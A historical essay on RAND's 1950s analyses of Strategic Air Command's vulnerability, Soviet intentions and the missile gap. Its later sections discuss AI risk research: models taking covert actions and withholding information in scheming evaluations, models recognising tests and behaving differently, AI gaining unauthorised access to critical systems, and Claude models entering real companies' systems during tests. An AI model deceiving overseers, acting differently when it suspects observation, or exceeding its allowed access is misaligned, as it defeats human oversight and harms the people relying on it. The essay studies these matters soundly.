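The bombers take fairly direct routes and cross the Distant Early Warning line, a chain of radars across the far north. On average, more than four hours pass between the first crossing and the bombers' arrival over SAC's bases. RAND assumed optimistically high losses to American defences, but about 120 bombers still reach their bomb release points.

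Many aircraft could take off within four hours, but RAND judged that most bombers would need longer to become combat-ready, which required a full crew on board and a working bombing system. In its calculation, about half of SAC's bombers and tankers survived the attack, but only 12 per cent took off ready for combat. The other survivors were scattered across the country and needed fuel, and some lacked ground crews or parts. A second Soviet wave could hit them where they landed.

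RAND then varied the route, the size of the attack and the number of aircraft on alert.

| Attack | SAC's state of alert | Aircraft that get away ready for combat |
|---|---|---|
| 500 bombers crossing the northern radar line | No alert | 12 per cent |
| 500 bombers crossing the northern radar line | One-third on alert | Slightly more than a third |
| 300 Bears flying around the line | No alert | A few per cent |
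| 300 Bears flying around the line | One-third, able to leave in an hour | At most 15 per cent |
| 300 Bears flying around the line | One-third, able to leave in 15 minutes | Nearly a third |

The smaller force does more damage because it avoids the northern radars, leaving over half the bases with less than an hour's warning. A rough, illustrative recalculation separates the effect of warning from the effect of alert. It multiplies the share of aircraft on alert by the share of bases warned in time for those aircraft to leave, and assumes that all the other aircraft are lost or unready. It also assumes that 45 per cent of bases have more than an hour's warning.

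- One-third on alert, leaving in an hour: 0.33 × 0.45, or about 15 per cent.
- Half on alert, leaving in an hour: 0.50 × 0.45, or about 23 per cent.
- One-third on alert, leaving in 15 minutes, with every base warned in time: 0.33 × 1, or about 33 per cent.

In this crude model, training the same crews to leave 45 minutes sooner saves more aircraft than putting 50% more aircraft on alert. It would probably also strain crews less and leave fewer armed aircraft at risk of accidents.

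RAND's most alarming calculation was that just 56 Soviet bombers, attacking in 1956, would damage or destroy 86 per cent of SAC's bombers. If that was right, the total size of the Soviet fleet hardly mattered. The attackers would approach mostly one at a time, at night, through gaps in American radar cover, including the Gulf of Mexico. Air traffic controllers and observers would see only a small rise in the normal number of unidentified aircraft.

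### What 5 per cent would buy

RAND's roughly fifty protective measures came to $3.4 billion over six years, out of nearly $70 billion planned for SAC and its defence. They had four aims: to make the Soviet Union send a larger and more visible raid, to detect it sooner, to get SAC moving faster, and to help the survivors regroup and strike. Some were cheap. RAND estimated that an alarm to alert every SAC base when a bomb had exploded at another would initially cost about $3 million. Aircraft shelters were the most expensive item.

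The case for shelters came from the threat of missiles. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) calculated that about 150 Soviet ICBMs could destroy more than 80 per cent of SAC's bombers. Radars near the bases might give two and a half to three minutes' warning, which "would barely permit even prayer".

But the early missiles would be inaccurate, and a shelter could exploit that. Analysts describe accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the distance from the aiming point within which half the missiles land. If *r* is the distance at which the explosion destroys the target, the chance that one missile destroys it is roughly:

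*P* = 1 − (1/2)^((*r* / CEP)²)

Wohlstetter and Hoffman assumed a 500-kiloton warhead and a CEP of three nautical miles, or about 18,200 feet. The explosion would destroy an unprotected bomber within 17,400 feet, so the formula gives about a 47 per cent chance of destroying it. A moderately strong underground shelter reduces *r* to about 3,600 feet and the chance to about 3 per cent. Because the formula squares the ratio of *r* to the CEP, cutting *r* to about a fifth cuts the chance to roughly a seventeenth.

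RAND estimated that the stronger shelters in its 1956 programme would raise the number of missiles the Soviet Union needed to destroy 80 per cent of SAC from 250 to 16,800. But the shelters could not protect against bombers that dropped large bombs accurately, so SAC still needed warning and a quick escape.

RAND also asked what else the Air Force could achieve with the same $3.4 billion. The Air Force could buy 90 more B-52s and 60 more tankers, but this would only raise the number of bases the Soviet Union had to hit from 55 to 61. After a Soviet attack with both missiles and bombers, that larger force, with no aircraft on alert, could destroy at most 8 per cent of a set of Soviet urban targets, compared with 85 per cent for the force with RAND's protective measures. Spending the money on keeping more aircraft in the air would raise the share aloft from 4 to 9 per cent.

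RAND had changed the objective from destroying Soviet industry to destroying cities, because most Soviet bombers would already have left their bases by the time SAC struck back. It admitted that nobody knew exactly how much destruction would deter an attack. It therefore repeated the comparison with weaker Soviet forces and a goal of destroying 40 per cent of the urban targets, equivalent to the 23 largest cities. Its mixture of measures was still much cheaper than relying on one or two kinds of defence.

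This is a strong argument for the programme, because an officer could doubt RAND's forecast of the Soviet bomber fleet and still conclude that unprotected aircraft were a poor use of money.

### How low were the low estimates?

RAND said it had used "reasonable-to-low" estimates of Soviet capabilities, and it had some grounds for saying so. Even its higher case, with 500 heavy bombers and 500 ICBMs, stayed within American intelligence projections. RAND also favored the American side in one of the 1956 attacks by assuming that its fighters would be about five times as effective as they had been in a recent exercise. And past intelligence estimates had often underrated how fast the Soviet Union would develop nuclear weapons and aircraft.

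RAND tested its advice against two possible Soviet forces, both stronger than the one the Soviet Union actually had by 1961. The main example included 500 heavy bombers, and the Soviet Union had well under half that number. The lower case included 300 Bear bombers and 250 ICBMs, but the Soviet Union had fewer bombers than that and far fewer ICBMs.

The massed attack is much weaker once the bomber numbers are corrected. In RAND's example, 120 of 500 bombers got through, or 24 per cent. If 200 had attacked and the same share had got through, 48 would have arrived, too few to send one to each of SAC's 55 bases. Defences would probably have stopped a larger share of the smaller force, since they would have had fewer targets.

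This correction doesn't rule out the 56-bomber raid, because the raid didn't require a large fleet. It would, however, have required extraordinary skill. Soviet crews would have had to cross unfamiliar territory in darkness, find their way through gaps in American radar and bomb accurately, all on their first attempt and without anyone discovering the plan. RAND allowed for breakdowns and navigation errors, and its team included Air Force officers with bomber experience, but no one could check those allowances against a real attack of this kind. RAND was much more cautious in its estimates of some Soviet equipment than in its estimates of how well Soviet crews could use it.

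RAND's analysts wrote that they did not think an attack was imminent, and that any assessment of enemy capabilities was "extremely hazardous". The report's more modest claim, that SAC's aircraft were easy targets and the Air Force could protect them cheaply, holds up well, and much better than its claim that the Soviet Union would be able to destroy most of the aircraft by 1961. RAND came close to threat inflation when it called the estimates low, because it could compare them only with other estimates, not with a reliable count of Soviet forces.

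Szalai (2014) argues more broadly, in *Wor(l)ds of Dr. Strangelove*, that RAND's nuclear ideas lasted less because they matched reality than because they could be presented in "scientific" and "rational" storylines. This criticism is too harsh on the base study, which used real distances and tanker costs that did not depend on guesses about Soviet plans. It applies better to the attack calculations, where a figure such as 86 per cent looks like a measurement but rests on a long chain of assumptions.

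### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

In 1958 Wohlstetter took the argument to a wider audience in an essay called "The Delicate Balance of Terror". He argued that hydrogen bombs on both sides would not automatically deter an attack, because keeping a second-strike force would take continuing effort. Many people had assumed instead that neither country would dare to attack the other once both had hydrogen bombs.

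The essay also discussed the missiles that the United States was planning to station at fixed, unprotected sites overseas. After a warning of attack, a commander can send bombers towards the Soviet Union and call them back if the warning proves false. Leaders would need much better evidence before firing a missile, because no one can reliably recall it, and by the time they had that evidence, an attack might have destroyed the missile.

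Dale O. Smith, an Air Force general, objected that overseas missiles created a dilemma for the attacker. If the Soviet Union hit the overseas bases first, the United States would gain extra warning. To hit them at the same moment as bases in the United States, the Soviet Union would have to launch its longest-range missiles first. American radars would detect those missiles, and the overseas bases could fire before the Soviet Union had launched the missiles aimed at them.

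In *On the Value of Overseas Bases*, Wohlstetter (1960) worked out the timing of a Soviet missile attack that would hit the San Francisco area and Okinawa simultaneously. A missile from Vladivostok would take about 24 minutes to reach the San Francisco area on a low path, and a radar in Alaska would detect it after 11. The Soviet Union would launch a second missile from Vladivostok at Okinawa about three minutes after that detection. To hit Vladivostok before the second launch, the Americans would have three minutes to recognise the attack, decide to retaliate, send the order and launch a missile from Okinawa, whose flight alone would take much longer than that.

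Wohlstetter was right about Smith's example. He also thought that the United States should not start a world war because of some signals on a radar screen, even if there had been time. But he assumed in his reply that the Soviet Union could time a large salvo precisely, much as RAND had assumed skilful crews in its bomber studies. He acknowledged that an accidental war might bring a smaller, less organised attack, which some unprotected American forces could survive.

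A more troublesome objection came from supporters of what Wohlstetter called Minimum Deterrence, who thought a country could deter an attack with a rather small effort and that preparing to limit the damage from a war might provoke one. Wohlstetter "strongly" disagreed and insisted that even good deterrence could fail. RAND's calculations could not settle the disagreement, because they did not show how many surviving bombers it would take to deter Soviet leaders.

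### RAND's list of routes to human extinction

In 2025 RAND applied a similar way of thinking to human extinction caused by AI, which also has no precedent. The physical scientist Michael Vermeer was first author of the study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. It considered three routes to extinction: nuclear war, engineered pathogens, and geoengineering, here meaning deliberately altering the climate to cause harm (The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

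The RAND team concluded that AI was currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could still cause great devastation if people programmed it to do so, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. According to the summary in ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the team found extinction by AI possible but extremely difficult, and pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war are "real, tangible concerns, more so than AI doom".

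As with Paxson's bombers, much depends on the criterion. Extinction is such a demanding one that a disaster killing 99 per cent of eight billion people would not meet it, because 80 million would survive. The RAND team's judgement that a single nuclear winter was unlikely to cause extinction is compatible with a catastrophe far worse than any in history. The study addresses the question in its title, but a government deciding how much to spend on AI safety also needs to know about disasters that some people would survive.

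In 1956 RAND wanted to show that SAC was vulnerable, and one workable attack was enough to do so. Its analysts said openly that the attacks they had described were "by no means the best the enemy could design", and a better one would only have strengthened their conclusion. The team behind the 2025 study, by contrast, can conclude that extinction is unlikely only if its list of routes has no important omissions, because an overlooked route could overturn the result. RAND also found in 1956 that missiles and bombers together were more dangerous than either alone, and studying nuclear war, disease and climate as separate routes can miss similar combined effects.

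There is still a good case for working from known routes. Researchers can check how a pathogen spreads or what a nuclear war would do to the climate, but not a route that no one has described, so it is reasonable to ask critics for at least a sketch of what is missing. The list is also useful to governments, because better defences against pandemics would save lives whether the pathogen came from an AI system, a terrorist or nature. The study gives good reasons to think these three routes are difficult, but weaker reasons to think extinction by any route is unlikely.

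Its conclusion also concerned what AI could do in the spring of 2025. One condition for serious harm was that the AI had enough access to critical systems. A later AI might gain some of that access without permission if it was good enough at finding and exploiting security holes. This would weaken one obstacle to extinction, though it would not make extinction likely.

Later in 2025, RAND used the same kind of list to study six ways AI could cause a major war. Its researchers again thought the scenarios unlikely to lead directly to disaster, because leaders usually manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages attacks, and institutions and human oversight limit the risk. These positive reasons for expecting restraint are more persuasive than a failure to find a dangerous route. A restraint such as human oversight can protect against scenarios that no one has listed, provided it still works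 when governments hand more of their decisions to AI.

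## How analysts imagined the opponent

RAND's analysts calculated what Soviet bombers could do to SAC, but predicting whether Soviet leaders would ever send them also required a view of what those leaders wanted and how much risk they would take to get it. RAND's staff never agreed on such a view. The analysts who studied the bombers imagined an attacker who planned as carefully as they did, while some of their colleagues came to think that no government behaved like that.

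### The "sensible, uncooperative enemy"

In its 1956 report on protecting SAC, RAND criticised official war games for fixing warning times and for often sending Soviet bombers straight into American defences. The designers did this to exercise the defences, but a real attacker would go around them. Such games could not show how SAC would fare against what the analysts called a "sensible, uncooperative enemy".

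RAND inferred what the enemy would do from his objective and the gaps in American defences. An attacker loses little if a city's defenders see him coming, because the city can't move, but bombers can take off if warned, so someone attacking their bases will try hard to cut the warning time. RAND reasoned that he would accept a less destructive first raid if it gave Strategic Air Command less warning, and rely on a second wave to destroy what was left. This reasoning required no knowledge of Soviet leaders, about whom American analysts knew very little.

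The assumption is a sound standard for designing defences. RAND wrote only that the enemy "may be" intelligent and that planners must allow for it. But the analysts went further when they considered a SAC that was large and unprotected. They argued that the Soviet Union could then win if, and only if, it struck first, so "it would become imperative for him to try". This inferred a Soviet motive from an American weakness, which is valid only if Soviet leaders thought war was likely anyway, or wanted victory badly enough to risk their own cities on an untried plan.

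### Pearl Harbor, signals and noise

RAND used the example of Japan to show that enemies do take such risks. At an American Army staff conference on 26 November 1941, officers thought the Japanese were unlikely to attack soon because an attack would be too hazardous for Japan. The officers also believed they knew a good deal about Japanese plans. Since April, Japanese planners had been debating whether the odds of a successful attack on Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60. Japan attacked even though most of them favoured the lower figure.

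The Japanese example shows that a government can accept a bad gamble and that outsiders can fail to foresee it, but it is much weaker evidence about the Soviet Union. Japan was running short of oil under an American embargo and expected its position to get worse. RAND estimated that the Soviet Union was getting stronger every year, which gave it a reason to wait. The Japanese planners were also quite unlike the sensible enemy, since most of them thought the attack would probably fail. RAND therefore imagined an opponent who would design an attack carefully but gamble in launching it. Such an opponent is possible, but his care and his willingness to gamble each need separate evidence.

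RAND's analysis of warning was sounder. An attacker can change his mind until he has irrevocably committed his forces, so the most positive answer intelligence analysts could ever give to whether the Soviets would attack was "Perhaps". An opponent can also tighten security so that fewer signs escape, or train so often that preparations for war look like another exercise. Even real Soviet preparations might be a precaution against an American attack.

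Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack in any given week is 1 in 1,000. A certain pattern of bomber flights would precede 90 per cent of attacks, but it also occurs in 5 per cent of ordinary weeks. An analyst who sees the pattern should put the chance of an attack at only about 1.8 per cent, because false alarms far outnumber real ones. More Soviet training flights could make the pattern nearly useless as a warning, even if the Soviet air force hid nothing. If the pattern occurred in 30 per cent of ordinary weeks, the chance of an attack when it appeared would drop to 0.3 per cent.

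The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, Albert Wohlstetter's wife, gave the fullest account of this problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), which RAND had cited before it was published. She used "signal" for a sign that points to a particular danger and "noise" for the irrelevant or contradictory signs around it. In 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. Some pointed to Pearl Harbor, but many more pointed elsewhere, and officers tended to notice whatever fitted the attack they already expected. The signals became obvious only after the attack, when everyone knew which ones to look for. In her view, the United States had lacked neither information nor competent people.

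RAND concluded in the 1956 report that SAC's survival must never depend on advance intelligence. It recommended matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so that commanders could take minor precautions on a vague warning but would never start a war because of one. Even an alert had a drawback, since crews standing by for an attack were not training.

This is good advice whether or not Soviet leaders were gamblers. But the point about concealment becomes dangerous if taken further. If a clever enemy would hide the signs of an attack, their absence doesn't reassure an analyst, who can end up with a belief that no observation could change. RAND avoided this in 1956 by treating concealment as a reason not to rely on warning, rather than as evidence that an attack was coming.

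### Reading the Politburo through Lenin

Nathan Leites, a political scientist at RAND, tried to work out the opponent's motives. In *The Operational Code of the Politburo* (1951), he searched the writings of Lenin and Stalin for the rules a Bolshevik leader was supposed to follow. Such a leader should push every advantage to its limit but know when to stop. He should retreat before superior strength without shame, and never let an enemy provoke him into acting too soon. Leites assumed that men trained on these texts would apply the rules to foreign policy.

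Leites described a Politburo that was hostile and patient, and that dreaded "adventures" that might cost the party everything it had won. This fits badly with the Pearl Harbor analogy. In his account, Soviet leaders might well exploit a defenceless SAC, but they would need to be very sure of it first, and a 40 per cent chance would not be enough.

It is hard to infer Soviet leaders' conduct from the texts. Lenin wrote much of the material for disputes among revolutionaries who had no state to lose, and a flexible enough code can explain both an advance and a retreat after the fact. Still, Leites at least asked what Soviet leaders believed, whereas the bomber analysts had imagined what they themselves would do as Soviet planners.

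### "An intellectualist fallacy"

Andrew Marshall, who joined RAND in 1949 and ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 (Schutte, *Casting Net Assessment*, 2015), made a more radical criticism. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966), a paper for American political scientists, he wrote that most analysis treated governments and armed forces as single rational decision-makers, when they were really complicated bureaucracies. He called it an "intellectualist" fallacy to explain their behaviour mainly by what their leaders were alleged to think.

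Marshall had reached this view with his colleague Joseph Loftus after they reconstructed how Soviet forces had developed from 1945 to the early 1960s. Analysts usually explained Soviet weapons as products of Soviet doctrine. But in Stalin's last years, when the military journals contained hardly any new doctrine, the Soviet Union began its atomic and missile programmes and gave air defence high priority. In the mid-1950s Soviet officers debated strategy at length, but their forces changed very little. The published debate was therefore a poor guide to what the Soviet Union would build next. Doctrine may still have influenced the forces, since weapons take years to build and Stalin could decide things without any published debate.

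Marshall drew another argument from a RAND planning game in which players designed Soviet and American forces year by year, under budget limits that were meant to be realistic. The players scrapped ineffective weapons too quickly, spent too much on new equipment and too little on upkeep, and designed forces that served one clear policy. Real forces were much messier, full of things left over from earlier decisions.

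He also objected to calculations that assumed both sides were equally skilled. In 1940 Germany had crushed French and British forces of about the same strength. RAND's bomber studies, which assumed skilful Soviet crews, were open to the same objection.

Marshall wanted analysts to model a government as an organisation that pursues several aims at once and adapts slowly. In this model, the lower levels offer leaders only a few options, and the organisation avoids decisions that depend on uncertain forecasts and draws sweeping lessons from one painful episode. He admitted that nobody yet had a working model of this kind, and thought that without one, forecasts more than four or five years ahead were doubtful. His criticism was therefore much stronger than the alternative he proposed. An Air Force officer choosing bases in 1956 could have learned little from his work except to distrust everyone's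 figures, including RAND's.

### The memory of 1941

From 1945 to the early 1960s, the Soviet Union spent more on air defence than on strategic offensive forces. The American Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later called its air defence effort "the greatest single military error in the world". According to Balzer's *Knowing Your Enemy* (2024), Loftus and Marshall traced the heavy spending on air defence and shorter-range nuclear forces to the German invasion of June 1941. Air defence was a separate service with a strong position in the Soviet military. The Ground Forces, which controlled the strategic missiles at first, had little interest in hitting targets across an ocean.

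The United States had far more long-range bombers than the Soviet Union and openly planned to use them, which is enough to explain the first years of Soviet spending on air defence. The memory of the German invasion in 1941 and the interests of the air defence service do more to explain why the spending stayed so high after missiles had overtaken bombers.

James Schlesinger, who was at RAND from 1963 to 1969 and later became Defense Secretary, applied the same argument to his own country. Balzer quotes his view that an "underlying Pearl Harbor complex" had driven the United States to build bombers and missiles quickly to close gaps that did not exist. Americans who feared a surprise attack assumed that the Soviet Union was preparing one, while Soviet planners were still thinking about another invasion from Western Europe.

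Mirror-imaging is the assumption that an opponent reasons and plans as the analyst would. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* blames it for the inflated bomber and missile forecasts of the 1950s, in which American estimators assumed that the Soviet Union would follow the American lead. At the Surprise Attack Conference of 1958, Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers, while Soviet delegates insisted that no surprise attack could begin without mobilising ground troops. Marshall thought the West should have proposed that each side monitor the forces it feared. He believed nobody did so because negotiators assumed that a fair agreement must treat both sides identically.

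Mirror-imaging can also make an opponent look less threatening than it is. McNamara concluded that nuclear superiority was worthless, and in 1965 he said the Soviets had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were not trying to catch up. The Soviets were in fact trying to catch up, and by the 1970s they had more land-based missiles than the United States.

In 1977 Jack Snyder, then an analyst at RAND, named this line of criticism "strategic culture" in his report *The Soviet Strategic Culture*. He used the term for the ideas, emotional responses and habits that a country's strategists acquire from one another. American officials were then planning limited nuclear strikes, hoping that both sides would hold back from destroying cities. Snyder warned that Soviet strategists had not learned these rules of restraint and might not follow them. They traditionally favoured limiting damage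 to their own country by destroying the enemy's weapons, without relying on the enemy to hold back.

### What Soviet officials remembered

Starting in 1990, John Hines, a former US Army officer and government analyst, interviewed Soviet generals, weapons designers and party officials about the years 1965 to 1985. The results appeared in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for Marshall's Pentagon office, and in a doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995). The interviews can't settle what Soviet leaders wanted in 1956, but they are the best available test of analysts' general pictures of the opponent.

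The Soviet evidence fits poorly with the assumption that the opponent would strike because he could. Nearly all the Soviet interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study which found that the country could not win a nuclear war even by striking first. It also recounts a general's story about a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, was briefed on a hypothetical American attack that killed 80 million Soviet citizens. When his staff asked him to press a button, he trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise.

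Soviet leaders nonetheless kept the option of pre-emption, or striking an enemy who seems about to strike. According to Burr and Savranskaya, Brezhnev renounced it only in 1980, and American officials had come to underrate it. American war plans also included a pre-emptive option. RAND's warning that vulnerable forces are dangerous therefore still holds, but war was more likely to start from fear on both sides during a crisis, with one government misreading the other's precautions.

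Soviet officers reasoned about American forces much as RAND had. They saw from satellite photographs that American missile silos were poorly protected and close together. They assumed that a country expecting to be hit first would protect its missiles better, so they concluded that these were meant for a first strike. Although the reasoning was plausible, the conclusion was wrong, or at least far too confident.

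The interviews mostly support Marshall on procurement. Hines found that the defence industry had more say than the armed forces over how many weapons the Soviet Union built. The industry was at one point developing twelve ICBMs simultaneously, and it kept producing obsolete tanks after better ones were available. American analysts who assumed that the generals had ordered all this read an aggressive plan into it. Sergei Blagovolin, one of the interviewees, described an equally poor Soviet estimate. Around 1971 he had worked on a study which concluded that the United States could produce 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year within months of mobilising. He believed that officials used these figures to justify the Soviet build-up.

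But American programmes also influenced what the Soviets built. Hines found that Soviet improvements in technology, such as missiles with several warheads, were largely responses to the United States. Soviet leaders also built a space shuttle because they wrongly took the American one for a military system. According to an essay in the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, American estimators hardly ever considered that Soviet programmes might be partly reactions to American ones. They overlooked this even though they could have asked their own government what it was building.

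Analysts who avoided mirror-imaging could also misjudge the Soviets. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B, the outside group of 1976, with warning the CIA against mirror-imaging. Team B was right that Soviet strategists did not separate deterring a war from being able to fight one. But its leader, Richard Pipes, later argued that the Soviets thought the better-prepared country could win a nuclear war, and the interviews contradict him. Snyder was closer to right, since Soviet officers did doubt that a nuclear war could stay limited. But several interviewees indicated that the leadership would have decided on the spot how to respond to a small American strike, so no theory of culture could have predicted the response.

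### How far to trust the witnesses

Hines asked the same questions where he could, tried to interview people alone, and went back to the best informed over several years. Many interviewees disliked tape recorders, so some of the records rest on notes or on his memory. Soviet archives from after the early 1960s were almost entirely closed to him, so he had few documents to check the interviews against.

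The witnesses sometimes contradicted one another on important matters. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the General Staff, dismissed reports of a Soviet war scare in the early 1980s and said nobody had considered war imminent. But General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for him, could not recall a tenser period since the Cuban missile crisis. Another official insisted that the American MX missile dated from the 1960s, and told Hines he was wrong when Hines said the programme came later.

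Generals also had an obvious reason to blame the defence industry for a ruinous arms race. One said that when an industrialist became defence minister in 1976, the military felt it "had been taken over by the enemy". But industrialists agreed that the officers often lost these arguments, so the finding reflects more than the generals' grievance. Marshall had sponsored the study and might have welcomed support for his old thesis, but he was not fully persuaded that industry had set the size of the force.

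### A coherent planner or a hot mess?

AI researchers disagree in a similar way about misaligned systems, meaning systems that act on goals their developers did not intend. Some expect these systems to behave like RAND's sensible enemy, pursuing a stable aim, planning over long periods and hiding what they are doing. Researchers call this scheming. Others expect advanced systems to fail erratically, in ways that resemble industrial accidents more than deliberate plots.

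Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the difference. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts:

*Error* = *bias*² + *variance*

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much the answers scatter. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, so its bias is zero and its variance is 16. The two models are equally inaccurate, but only the first always errs in the same direction. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which runs from 0 to 1.

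Researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more steps they took, the more their errors came from variance. To check whether this was only because hard questions take longer, the researchers compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

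Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measurements support this only partly. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 60 to 8 and variance from 40 to 12, incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while total error drops from 100 to 20. Inconsistent results also don't prove an inconsistent goal. A burglar who tries a door every night and gets in half the time has a stable goal. Consistent errors don't prove a consistent goal either, since a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may simply lack the relevant knowledge.

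The researchers believe their tasks had well-chosen targets, but they worry that if developers train models towards the wrong target, consistent error could come to dominate as the models improve. They also found that averaging several attempts reduced variance, as theory predicts, though an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again.

The Soviet case also suggests that an incoherent opponent can be very dangerous. Marshall was right that the Soviet Union was not a single-minded planner, but its quarrelling ministries still produced thousands of nuclear weapons. An incoherent opponent requires different precautions, such as checks on every irreversible action, and there is less reason to expect deception from it.

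A second challenge to the scheming picture came from the UK AI Security Institute. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Enthusiastic trainers thought the apes were signing sentences, but later analysis of the films found that one chimpanzee, Nim, was mostly responding to his teachers' prompts. Summerfield's group thought scheming researchers made similar mistakes. They relied too much on anecdotes, used too little theory, and readily described models in human terms. The group asked for clear hypotheses and proper control conditions.

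Researchers can partly meet that demand. In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They counted covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the user, across 26 evaluations. OpenAI's o3 took such actions in 13 per cent of cases before anti-scheming training and 0.4 per cent afterwards. Measuring this change in behaviour requires no theory about what the model wants. The result doesn't establish that o3 had a long-term plan, so it answers the complaint about anecdotes better than the complaint about interpretation.

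### When a model recognises the test

Schoen's group also found that the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, more aware models took fewer covert actions, so some of the improvement might disappear outside tests.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

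Another invented example shows why this weakens the evidence. Suppose a trustworthy model behaves well in 99 per cent of tests and an untrustworthy one in 60 per cent. Ten clean results are then about 150 times as likely to come from the trustworthy model. If the untrustworthy model recognises tests and behaves well in 98 per cent of them, that ratio falls to about 1.1, and the results barely help the tester tell the two models apart.

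Recognising a test can also distort results in the other direction. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may act more recklessly than it otherwise would, and Claude models have entered real companies' systems during tests they had been told were simulations. The 96 per cent figure therefore doesn't prove scheming. A model may mention tests because its training included many of them, and then behave as it would have anyway.

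AI researchers can repeat a task with the signs of a test removed and compare the results. RAND had no such remedy, because no one could rerun 1956 to see what the Soviet Union did when it felt unobserved. The comparison gets harder as models recognise tests more often. If a model shows signs of suspecting an evaluation in 96 per cent of runs, only about 40 runs in a thousand show none. Those 40 may be unusual in other ways, and the model may have suspected a test in some of them without writing it down.

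## How secret intelligence produced the missile gap

RAND's calculations of a missile attack depended on how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have, and RAND had no way of counting them. Between 1957 and 1961, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by the early 1960s, when the United States would have only a few dozen. Politicians and journalists called this expected lead the missile gap, but in mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers.

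### The bomber gap

The agencies had already made a similar mistake about bombers. In July 1955 American air attachés at a Moscow air display counted 28 Bisons, a new Soviet heavy bomber. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of what followed. Air Force intelligence assumed the Soviet Union had built about twice as many Bisons as it had shown. It worked out the Moscow factory's floor space from German wartime photographs, and assumed that the factory ran two shifts and that a second factory would follow. It then applied a "learning curve", American aircraft makers' rule for how quickly output rises with practice. In 1956 the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

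A CIA team under the economist Edward Proctor looked at the numbers on the bombers' tails. It found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed, so output was about half the estimate. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. At the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Timothy Naftali said that Soviet pilots had flown the same planes past several times, although Kaplan had written in 1983 that nobody had confirmed this.

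The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 ended the argument. According to Kaplan, the agencies could now accept that the Soviet Union was building few bombers, because they supposed it was building missiles instead, and they kept the figure of 500.

### The estimates and the launchers

In late 1957, US intelligence agencies moved their forecast of the first operational Soviet ICBMs, about ten prototypes, from 1960–61 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*. In their joint estimate that December (CIA, 1957), they judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles about a year after the first ten, and 500 within two or at most three years of them. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, reports that Air Force intelligence expected 500 in 1960, while the CIA expected 100. His Air Force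 figure is second-hand, but it fits the earliest date the joint estimate allowed for 500 missiles.

The table compares the main estimates with the launcher count the CIA later established. The 1957 figures are for missiles, while the later ones are for launchers, or missiles already on them, because a missile can't be fired without a launcher.

| Estimate | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
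|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957, Air Force | 500 | – | – | – |
| Late 1957, CIA | 100 | – | – | – |
| December 1957, joint (possible force) | 100–500 | – | 500 | – |
| February 1960, joint | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, CIA | – | – | – | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | – | About 200 | – | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | – | About 50 | – | 200 |
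| June 1961, joint | – | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961, Air Force | – | At least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | – | "A few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| September 1961, joint | – | 10–25 | – | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | – | About 50 | About 100 | About 250 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

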